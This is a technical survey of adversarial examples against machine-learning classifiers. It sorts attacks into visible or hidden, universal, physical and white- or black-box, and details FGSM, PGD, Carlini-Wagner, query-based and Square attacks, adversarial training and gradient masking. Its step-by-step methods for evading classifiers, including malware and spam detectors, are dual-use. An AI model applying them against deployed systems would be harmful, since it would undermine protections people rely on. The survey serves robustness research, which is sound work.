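# Types of adversarial examples: visible or hidden, universal or input-specific, physical or digital, white-box or black-box

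## What adversarial examples are and the four questions that sort them

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known kind is a photograph with pixel values altered so slightly that people see the same picture, but an image-recognition model labels it incorrectly. Researchers have also made adversarial examples by putting stickers on road signs, printing eyeglass frames, and altering sound recordings, the wording of emails and the contents of PDF files.

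Four questions sort adversarial examples. Do people notice the change? Does the same change work on many inputs or only one? Does the attacker edit a data file or alter something in the physical world? How much does the attacker know about the model? Most combinations of answers are possible, because each answer specifies a different part of the same mathematical problem.

### Classifier, loss and gradient

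A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image classifier, x is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually scaled from 0 to 1. The model computes a score for every label and returns the highest-scoring label. Its loss, L(f(x), y), is a number that measures how badly those scores fit the correct label y. The loss is close to zero when y has nearly all the confidence and large when another label has it. The gradient of the loss is a list as long as x, and each entry gives how fast the loss changes as the corresponding number in x increases slightly.

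Engineers train a neural network by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters and adjusting those parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker can use the same method on the input. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) explains that early attacks on neural networks kept the parameters fixed and used gradients to update the image until the network misclassified it.

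### A broad definition and a narrow one

Researchers define "adversarial example" more or less broadly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the term for inputs formed by applying "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" to examples from a dataset. Under this definition, the attacker starts with an ordinary input, normally one that the model handles correctly, and may change it only slightly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a broader definition, which Goodfellow had also helped write, that covers any input an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake.

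The two definitions classify some ordinary cases differently. Papernot and colleagues mention an image full of noise that a network labelled a television with high confidence. Only the broad definition covers that image, because there is no original for it to stay close to. The same is true of a message that a spammer writes from scratch to get around a filter.

*Evasion Attacks* (2026) still uses the narrow definition, which requires the altered input to stay close to the original. This requirement makes the mathematics cleaner, but it largely settles in advance whether an attack is visible or hidden, because it leaves little room for changes that people can see. A classification that includes visible attacks therefore needs the broad definition. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, describe the idea that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed as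 the main misconception about such attacks.

### From spam filters to ostriches

Adversarial examples were studied before they had that name. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word. According to Biggio and Roli, these attacks altered the most heavily weighted words first so that the message stayed readable. For some years people hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to evade. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files worked on only 0.025% of the files. The rate was low because the attack was weak. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues easily evaded nonlinear malware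 detectors by following the gradient of the classifier's output.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made the same discovery in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* while trying to understand what image-recognition networks learn. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected a conspicuous change, such as a different background. The change they found was almost invisible. They altered photographs so that a network called AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps that image files usually use. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

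Their tests on handwritten digits show that adversarial perturbations are very different from ordinary noise. Optimised perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half of them still received the right label.

### Evasion, threat models and norms

All of these are evasion attacks, which change the input to an already trained model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes them from poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data or the model's parameters, and privacy attacks, which extract information about the training data or the model.

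Any claim about an evasion attack assumes a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives a standard one. The attacker wants the model to output either any wrong label or a particular wrong label, knows the model's architecture, parameters, defences and gradients, and may add to the input x a perturbation δ whose norm is at most ε, the budget. Changing any of these conditions changes what the results mean. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on AI systems acting in the physical world, says that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across different ones.

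A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The L0 norm counts the values that changed, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the L∞ norm is the largest single change. One perturbation can be smaller than another by the L0 norm but much larger by the other two. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, shows a picture of a robin that a network no longer recognises after changes of at most 4/255 per value. If every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels changes by that much, the L0 norm is 150,528, the L2 norm is about 6.1 and the L∞ norm is about 0.016. If the attacker instead turns a black square of 50 by 50 pixels white, the L0 norm is 7,500, the L2 norm is about 87 and the L∞ norm is 1.

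### The common problem

Researchers have posed the attacker's task in two ways. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label. Biggio and colleagues fixed the greatest distance that the attacker may move and, within it, looked for the input that the model gets most confidently wrong. Their reason was practical: an input that only just crosses the boundary between two labels fails as soon as the defender shifts the threshold a little. The fixed-budget version also extends naturally to many inputs and many viewing conditions:

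$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\Big[\,L\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The attacker chooses the perturbation δ, from a set S of allowed perturbations, that makes the average loss as large as possible over inputs x (each with its correct label y) and viewing conditions t. A viewing condition is anything that changes the input before it reaches the model, such as a different distance, angle or light. The usual textbook attack, which Guo and colleagues also start from, is the simplest case, with one image, no viewing conditions and S defined by a limit on the norm of δ.

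Whether people notice the change depends on S. For a hidden attack, S contains only perturbations within a small budget, on the assumption that nobody will see them. For a visible attack, S may allow any change inside a confined region, or anything else the attacker can get away with; Gilmer and colleagues distinguish several such sets of rules. S also reflects the limits of the medium. An attacker can add content to a malicious PDF but cannot feasibly remove it, so S contains only additions.

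Whether a perturbation is universal or input-specific depends on which inputs the average covers. A perturbation optimized for a single x can exploit anything peculiar to that input. When the average covers thousands of inputs, one δ has to raise the loss across most of them, so it can't rely on the peculiarities of any one input.

The average over t serves the same purpose for physical attacks. A digital attacker gives the model a finished file, so t drops out. An attacker who puts an object in front of a camera cannot control the camera's position, and a perturbation computed for one position may well fail from another.

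The attacker's knowledge determines how they can solve the formula, although it isn't part of the formula itself. An attacker who has the whole model computes the gradient directly. One who has only a similar model, called a surrogate, computes the gradient on that model and hopes that the result carries over to the target. An attacker who has neither can submit inputs to the target and use the outputs to work out which way to move.

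### A stop sign as the running case

Papernot and colleagues imagined a driverless car that fails to stop because someone has slightly altered a stop sign. Two years later, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) stuck black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. Their classifier, trained on 17 common American road signs, labelled the bare sign correctly every time but labelled the stickered sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions. When they filmed the stickered sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour, the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled.

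The stickers are visible, but they imitate graffiti, which people expect on road signs and ignore. The attack is physical and specific to one object. It is white-box because the researchers used the classifier's architecture and weights. In the formula, S confined the change to a masked region on the face of the sign, x was that one sign, and t ranged over photographs from different distances and angles, plus simulated changes such as brightness. With a different S, in which the stickers formed the words LOVE and HATE instead of abstract blocks, the attack worked from only 10 of the 15 positions, though the researchers suspected that a mismatch in where the regions were placed contributed to the drop.

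Changing the answer to one of the four questions gives a different attack. For example, *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) puts the sticker on the camera instead of the object, so the attacker no longer has to tamper with each object.

The famous stop-sign result is narrow because the researchers cropped every image around the sign by hand before classifying it. With rougher, partly random crops, the success rate averaged 70%. A car must also use a detector to find the sign in the scene first, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickers did not fool the detectors available at the time. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method succeeded against detectors.

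### Why the target is a separate matter

Attackers also differ in the error they want, a distinction the four questions don't cover. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong label and raises the loss on the correct one, as in the formula above. In a targeted attack, such as the stop-sign attack, the attacker picks a label y\* and lowers the loss on that label instead. This change doesn't affect S, either average or the source of the gradient, so every combination of answers to the four questions has a targeted and an untargeted version.

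Targeted attacks are usually harder, because the nearest wrong label may not be the one the attacker wants. Eykholt and colleagues also put stickers on a coffee mug to make a classifier label it "cash machine". The classifier did so in 71.4% of the test positions and gave a wrong label in all of them. The meaning of "targeted" varies between authors. Biggio and Roli speak of error-specific and error-generic attacks where most others say targeted and untargeted, and they reserve "targeted" for attacks aimed at particular samples or users.

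### How other schemes divide the field

Published taxonomies cover some of the four questions and omit others. Papernot and colleagues use a grid that classifies attacks by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker has to work with. The four goals are lowering the model's confidence, causing any wrong label, producing some input that receives a chosen label, and making a given input receive a chosen label. The five kinds of attacker have the network and its training data, the network alone, the training data alone, the ability to query the model, or a fixed collection of its past inputs and outputs. The grid does not separate physical attacks from digital ones, so the stop sign with stickers belongs in the same cell as the digitally altered digits on which Papernot and colleagues tested their own method.

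Biggio and Roli describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. They break knowledge into four components: the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker with perfect knowledge has all four. One with limited knowledge typically knows the features, and often the kind of algorithm, but has to collect substitute data. They note that even an attacker in their last category, zero knowledge, knows what task the model performs. Anyone who attacks an image network, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels.

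In NIST's March 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They recognise three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge but may be able to query the model, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere between. They treat universal and physical attacks as kinds of evasion and discuss both under the white-box heading. This placement is convenient because the early examples were white-box, but neither kind inherently needs full access. They also note that universal perturbations carry over from one network architecture to another.

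Two other schemes from 2025 have a separate axis that distinguishes physical from digital attacks. Guo and colleagues classify by knowledge, mechanism, objective and domain, where the domain is pixel space, the physical world or the model's internal representations. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for assessing risks to machine-learning systems, includes an "execution mode" that is digital, physical or hybrid.

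| Scheme | Do people notice? | One input or many? | Digital or physical? | Attacker's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | No category | No category | No category | Five levels, from full knowledge to past inputs and outputs |
| Biggio and Roli | A constraint on capability | No category | A constraint on capability | Perfect, limited, zero |
| Vassilev and colleagues | A frequent constraint | A kind of evasion | A kind of evasion | White-, gray-, black-box |
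| Guo and colleagues | A measure of attack quality | No category | Part of the attack's domain | White-, grey-, black-box |
| Shapira and colleagues | No category | No category | Digital, physical, hybrid | White-, gray-, black-box |

The attacker's knowledge is the only one of the four questions that appears in all five schemes, and even its categories are not defined consistently. In their general definitions, Vassilev and colleagues count the training data as part of white-box knowledge and give an attacker who has the model and its parameters, but not the data, as an example of gray-box. When they discuss evasion, they require only the architecture and parameters for white-box. The looser definition suits evasion better, because an attacker who has the architecture and parameters can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input without seeing the training data.

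## Attacks with full access to the model

The white-box attacks below all start from the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and differ in how they turn it into a perturbation. A linear model is the simplest example of why this works.

### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. Suppose a positive score means "stop sign". A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can change each value by at most ε, so they do the most damage by lowering each value that has a positive weight and raising each value that has a negative one, both by ε. The score then falls by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to explain why adversarial examples exist.

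A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose a logistic classifier, which converts a score into a probability, has weights that are all of size 0.01. If the attacker moves every value by 1/255, a single brightness step, in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. That is enough to reduce the classifier's confidence in "stop sign" from 95% to about 5%. If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015, which is 388 times smaller.

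Training on random noise does little to protect a network against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits to which they had randomly added or subtracted ε. It misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the sum above roughly applies to them too, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easier. Their main evidence was that an attack derived from the linear case also fools deep networks. Their argument contradicted some earlier researchers, who had blamed adversarial examples on the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

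### The fast gradient sign method

That attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which puts the gradient in the place of the weights:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the loss on the correct label. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The attacker moves each value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. The targeted version uses the loss on the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

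The attack can ignore the size of each gradient entry because an L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so moving an unimportant pixel by the full ε leaves the other pixels just as free to change. It needs only one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### Projected gradient descent

FGSM uses the gradient at the original image, and the gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

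$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π projects the result back into the allowed set. For an L∞ budget, Π clips every value to within ε of the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Without the projection, those steps could move a value 14/255 from the original, which exceeds the budget.

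An attack that increases the model's loss step by step may get stuck at a low local maximum. To check, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each of two datasets and restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each image. The maxima it found were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that the experiment can't rule out a rare, much higher maximum.

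### Searching for the smallest perturbation

FGSM and PGD increase the model's loss as much as they can while keeping the perturbation within a set size limit. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest perturbation that makes the model output a wrong label.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with a linear classifier that has two labels, where the shortest way to the other label is a straight line to the boundary:

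$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w$$

In this formula, f(x) is the score. In the example above, an image with a score of 5.9 would need a perturbation of L2 length 1.52, or 1/255 for every value. This matches the FGSM perturbation only because all the weights have the same size. With unequal weights, DeepFool changes the heavily weighted values more.

DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, moves the image to the boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats until the label changes. When there are more than two labels, it moves toward the nearest boundary. It estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap between the original label's score and the other label's score by the length of the difference between their gradients. Finally, it enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to push the image across the boundary.

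On GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, the average DeepFool perturbation was 0.19% of the image's L2 length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per image and FGSM took 80. The size comparison favours DeepFool because size is measured in the L2 norm, and FGSM is designed for L∞. DeepFool also doesn't guarantee the smallest possible perturbation, because each step considers only the nearest boundary.

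Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, spent far more computation to find small targeted perturbations. The L2 version of their attack solves

$$\min_\delta\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot g(x+\delta),\qquad g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

where t is the label the attacker wants and Z contains the network's raw scores (logits), before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The term g is positive while some other label leads. With κ = 0 it reaches zero once the target catches up, and from then on only the size of the perturbation matters. A larger κ produces a more confident error. The attack runs as follows:

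1. Write each pixel value as ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimise over w, so that the result is always a valid image.
2. Choose a constant c and minimise the sum by gradient descent.
3. Raise c if the attack failed and lower it if it succeeded, and repeat to find the smallest c that works.
4. Round the pixels to the 256 levels of an image file. If rounding spoils the attack, repair it by changing one pixel value at a time.

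Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the second term. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss and the usual choice in earlier attacks, performed worst. Terms built on probabilities can have a tiny gradient near the original image and a large one near the boundary, so no single value of c works for the whole search. Terms built on raw scores mostly avoid this problem. The finished attack could cause errors in one network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

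| Attack | Fixed in advance | Optimised | Usual norm | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Budget | Loss | L∞ | One |
| PGD | Budget | Loss | L∞ | One per step, often 7 to 100 steps |
| DeepFool | Any wrong label | Size of the perturbation | L2 | One per label at each step |
| Carlini-Wagner | A chosen label | Size of the perturbation | L2, with L0 and L∞ versions | Thousands |

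Researchers also combine the two families. Mądry and colleagues used PGD to optimise the Carlini-Wagner objective, with a fixed limit on perturbation size. Nearly a decade later, in 2026, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* did the equivalent by testing its defence with FGSM, PGD and a 30-step Carlini-Wagner attack under an L∞ limit.

### Training on the attacks

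The most durable defence is to train the network on examples produced by these attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mixture of ordinary and FGSM-altered digits, and its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that when large perturbations were allowed, their FGSM-trained networks had no resistance to PGD. FGSM generates a narrow set of examples, which a network can learn to handle without becoming robust to anything else.

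They trained against PGD instead, which amounts to solving

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem for one image. At each training step, PGD perturbs the images in the batch, and the engineer then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed versions. With seven PGD steps, this takes about eight gradient computations where ordinary training takes one.

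Mądry and colleagues trained a network against PGD and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD, with both attacks limited to changing each pixel value by 8/255 of its full range. With ordinary training, the same architecture labelled 95.2% of unaltered images correctly. When they trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving every image the same label.

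### Accuracy under attack

More recently, Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested CIFAR-10 networks at four limits on perturbation size with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no hand-tuning. Two are versions of PGD, and a third looks for minimal perturbations. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only queries to the model, so AutoAttack results are not purely white-box.

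| Network and training | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 91.67% | 39.15% | 6.46% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, PGD-trained | 74.39% | 68.33% | 62.14% | 49.59% | 28.40% |
| WideResNet-34, ordinary | 93.55% | 37.51% | 5.62% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| WideResNet-34, PGD-trained | 83.85% | 80.07% | 75.96% | 66.31% | 45.52% |

The ordinary networks are useless once the perturbation reaches 4/255. PGD training lowers the smaller network's accuracy on unaltered images by 17 percentage points, and that network still gets most images wrong at 8/255. The larger network loses less accuracy on unaltered images and gains more under attack, which is consistent with what Mądry and colleagues found about network size.

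Redgrave and Czajka's method, SIP-AT, leaves the regions that matter most for recognition unperturbed during training. On ResNet-18 it did better than PGD training on every measure, with 82.34% accuracy on unaltered images and 35.10% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. On WideResNet-34 it raised accuracy on unaltered images to 86.07%, but its accuracy at 8/255 was 36.50%, nine points below PGD training. Which method is better therefore depends on the budget, and 8/255 is a large one, because most people in the same paper's survey could tell that such images had been altered.

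Larger images seem to be more fragile, as the linear argument predicts. Redgrave and Czajka trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on 224-by-224 photographs of birds, and an attack with a budget of 1/255 cut its accuracy from 73.72% to 0.15%. The CIFAR-10 networks kept more than a third of their accuracy at the same budget. The bird images have 49 times as many values as the CIFAR-10 images, but they also belong to 200 similar classes, so image size may not account for the whole difference.

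RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack or any stronger attack that someone has reported. Its best CIFAR-10 result, with each pixel value changed by at most 8/255, is 73.71%, from a very large model whose training included 300 million synthetic images. That model scores 93.68% on unaltered images. The undefended model listed for comparison scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best accuracy under attack is 42.66%.

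The CIFAR-10 record dates from 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found in July 2026 that the leaderboard had no models from after 2024, so it may lag behind current research. The paper also found that, on unaltered images, the defended CIFAR-10 models for the 8/255 test were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, where the test allows changes of up to 4/255, the gap was 8.5 points.

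### The case for assuming full access

Few outsiders have the weights of the model they want to fool, so white-box figures can exaggerate what they could do. Mądry and colleagues measured the difference on their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network. Seven-step PGD cut the network's accuracy to 50.0% when computed on the network itself, to 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy, and only to 86.0% when computed on a copy with ordinary training.

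Researchers usually defend white-box testing on the grounds that it measures the worst case. A defence that passes doesn't depend on keeping the weights secret. One that works only against attackers without access may fail if the weights leak or an attacker builds a better copy of the model. Carlini and Wagner called assuming full access "conservative and realistic", because an attacker who can query a model can train a substitute and attack that.

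Attackers also have full access to many models because the developers publish the weights. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran PGD directly on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, two open-weight models that answer questions about images. Both became less accurate. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate before the attack but lost less accuracy under it, so accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to robustness. For a model whose weights stay private, white-box results give a bound on the danger but don't predict how large it will be in practice.

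How tight the bound is depends on the attack. A successful attack shows that a model is weak, but a failed one doesn't prove that the model is robust, because a stronger attack may still succeed. A mathematical proof can establish robustness, but with a loss of accuracy on unaltered images. RobustBench lists one network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. AutoAttack lowers the network's accuracy to 32.64%, so a better attack could lower it by at most another 0.4 percentage points, but the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

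### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A defence can defeat gradient-based attacks by making the gradient useless, without removing any adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. The standard example is defensive distillation, which in its first tests cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

Distillation trains one network, then trains a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities. During training, the engineer divides the raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. The network learns to produce larger scores to compensate, and they stay large when the engineer removes T after training. If there are only two labels and the correct one scores 5 higher, the wrong one gets a probability of about 0.7%, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to this probability. If the difference grows to 500, the probability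 is around 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. FGSM changes each pixel according to the sign of the gradient, so a gradient of zero leaves the image unchanged.

Defensive distillation does not remove adversarial examples. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified a standard attack by shrinking the model's scores before computing the gradient, as the defense does during training, and by making two other small changes. The modified attack produced the label they wanted on 96.4% of handwritten digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their later attack works on the raw scores, so it does not need this rescaling, and it succeeded on every image they tried.

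Other defences looked sound because the people testing them used weak attacks. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.7. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey rectangle, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The 70% therefore reflected the weakness of FGSM. RobustBench lists several published defences with almost no accuracy under AutoAttack, including one from a leading 2020 conference that falls from 93.79% to 0.26%.

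One warning sign is that an attack with less information beats one with more. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All kept 18.50% accuracy under the standard AutoAttack run, but repeated restarts of Square Attack, which uses no gradients, helped bring it down to 7.40%. Another defence, built on differential equations, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% accuracy when the testers added perturbations computed on the simpler network it was developed from. Those perturbations should not have helped so much if the defence's own gradients had been informative.

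The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs for the particular defence. If a defence contains a step with no useful gradient, the tester can keep that step in the forward pass and replace it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard because adaptive attacks take a lot of time and can't be standardised, but it also accepts results from adaptive attacks. It excludes defences that rely on randomness or run an optimisation loop on each input, since these often hinder gradient attacks without adding much robustness.

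The restrictions can still miss a defense that makes a network look more robust than it is. MeanSparse flattens small variations in a trained network's internal features, which removes the gradient there. It appeared to raise the robust accuracy of the network that holds the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28%, and Bunzel, who used AutoAttack scores alone, ranked it first. An attack that used a smooth substitute for the flattening step reduced the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the network's accuracy without MeanSparse.

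## Attacks that can only query the model

An attacker without a model's parameters can't run backpropagation through it. But if they can submit inputs and read the outputs, they can try changes to an input and see which ones raise the loss. Each trial takes a query, so researchers judge these attacks largely by how many queries they need.

### What a black-box attacker may have

Black-box attackers can't see inside the target model, but they differ in what access and data they do have. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them along four dimensions. The first is whether the attacker can query the target before making the real attempt. Someone writing malware, for example, may be unable to test it against the victim's virus scanner. The second is whether the interface returns only the label, the scores of the k highest-scoring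 labels (top-k), or the scores of all labels. The other two are the quality of the attacker's own data, meaning how much it overlaps with the target model's training data, and its quantity, meaning whether there is enough to train a useful model.

Together the four dimensions make a grid of 24 cells:

| Attacker's data | No queries | Label only | Top-k scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, too little to train on | Studied | Studied | One attack | Studied |
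| No overlap, enough to train on | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Partial overlap, too little | Studied | Empty | Empty | Studied |
| Partial overlap, enough | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Complete overlap, too little | Studied | Studied | Empty | Studied |
| Complete overlap, enough | Studied | Studied | Empty | Studied |

Half of the cells are empty, including some that describe ordinary attackers. For example, someone who wants to fool a medical-image classifier can download ImageNet, which has plenty of images but from a different distribution. Suya and colleagues think this case may be the most relevant in practice, yet they found no attack designed for it. Commercial interfaces often return a few top scores, but only one attack in the survey was designed for that setting. The cell with the most attacks covers attackers who can't query the target but have a ready-made model trained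 on the same kind of data, which is easy to set up in a laboratory.

An attacker who receives top-k scores can ignore them and run an attack that needs only labels, so an empty cell doesn't mean that the attacker is harmless.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who receives all the scores can compute the loss and measure its gradient numerically. The simplest method, finite differences, nudges one input value up and down by a small amount h and compares the two losses:

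$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x+he_i)-L(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

L(x) is the loss on input x, and eᵢ is a perturbation that changes only the i-th value. Each value takes two queries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries, and ten steps of PGD would take about three million. An attacker who has the model gets the same gradient from a single backward pass.

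*ZOO* (2017) made finite differences usable by updating the image one coordinate at a time, without first estimating the full gradient. Its attack optimised the Carlini-Wagner objective and performed about as well as the original white-box attack, but needed more iterations.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, saved far more queries by measuring the loss along random directions. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), estimates the gradient as

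$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

where each uᵢ is an image-sized array of random numbers from a normal distribution and σ sets how far the attacker moves along it. The difference between the two losses gives the slope in that direction. Directions with a steep slope then count for more in the sum. With 50 pairs, an estimate takes 100 queries, about 3,000 times fewer than finite differences.

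The estimate is very noisy, because 50 directions cover little of a space with 150,528 dimensions. If the loss is roughly linear near the image, the estimate lies at about 89 degrees to the true gradient, compared with about 90 for a random guess. If the gradient's entries are all the same size, about 50.7% of the estimated signs are right. On the linear stop-sign classifier described earlier, a step of 1/255 with those signs lowers the score by about 0.09. The exact gradient lowers it by 5.9, while random signs typically shift it by 0.015 in either direction. Each step therefore makes a little progress, and the attacker can take many steps. Ilyas and colleagues also used momentum, which carries over part of the previous estimates and averages out some of the noise.

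The attack was tested on Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, using 1,000 images with a random target label for each. It could change each pixel value by at most 0.05 (the L∞ limit), or about 13 brightness steps. It succeeded on 99.2% of the images and took a median of 11,550 queries.

A targeted attack is harder when the interface returns only the top label and its score, because the reply for the original image doesn't include the target's score. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a photograph of the target class. They alternated between moving it towards the original image and raising the target's score, while keeping the target as the top label. This version succeeded on 93.6% of images with a median of 49,624 queries. With a larger perturbation budget of 0.1, it also made Google's Cloud Vision service label a photograph of skiers as "dog".

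When an interface returns only labels, the attack queries 50 slightly noisy copies of the image and uses the number that keep the target label in place of the score. The median rose to 2.7 million queries, with 90% success on 100 images. That is 54 times the median for the top-score version, roughly as expected when each score takes 50 queries.

### Random search

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, did without a gradient estimate altogether. Under an L∞ budget, their attack works as follows:

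1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers each colour channel by the full budget ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position and set the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε, with one random sign per colour channel.
3. Query the model. Keep the square if it reduced the correct label's lead over the best wrong label, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, until the label changes or the queries run out.

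On a 224-by-224 image with a limit of 10,000 queries, the squares start about 50 pixels wide and end at about 3.

Every candidate changes nearly every value by the maximum allowed, as successful L∞ perturbations usually do. The shape of the change also matters because convolutional networks scan an image with small square filters. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a square patch contains more complete filter positions than any other arrangement of rectangles with the same area. Their attack needed an average of 401 queries to fool a ResNet-50 when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs, 153 when it changed the same number of pixels in squares with independent signs, and 73 when the squares had one sign per channel.

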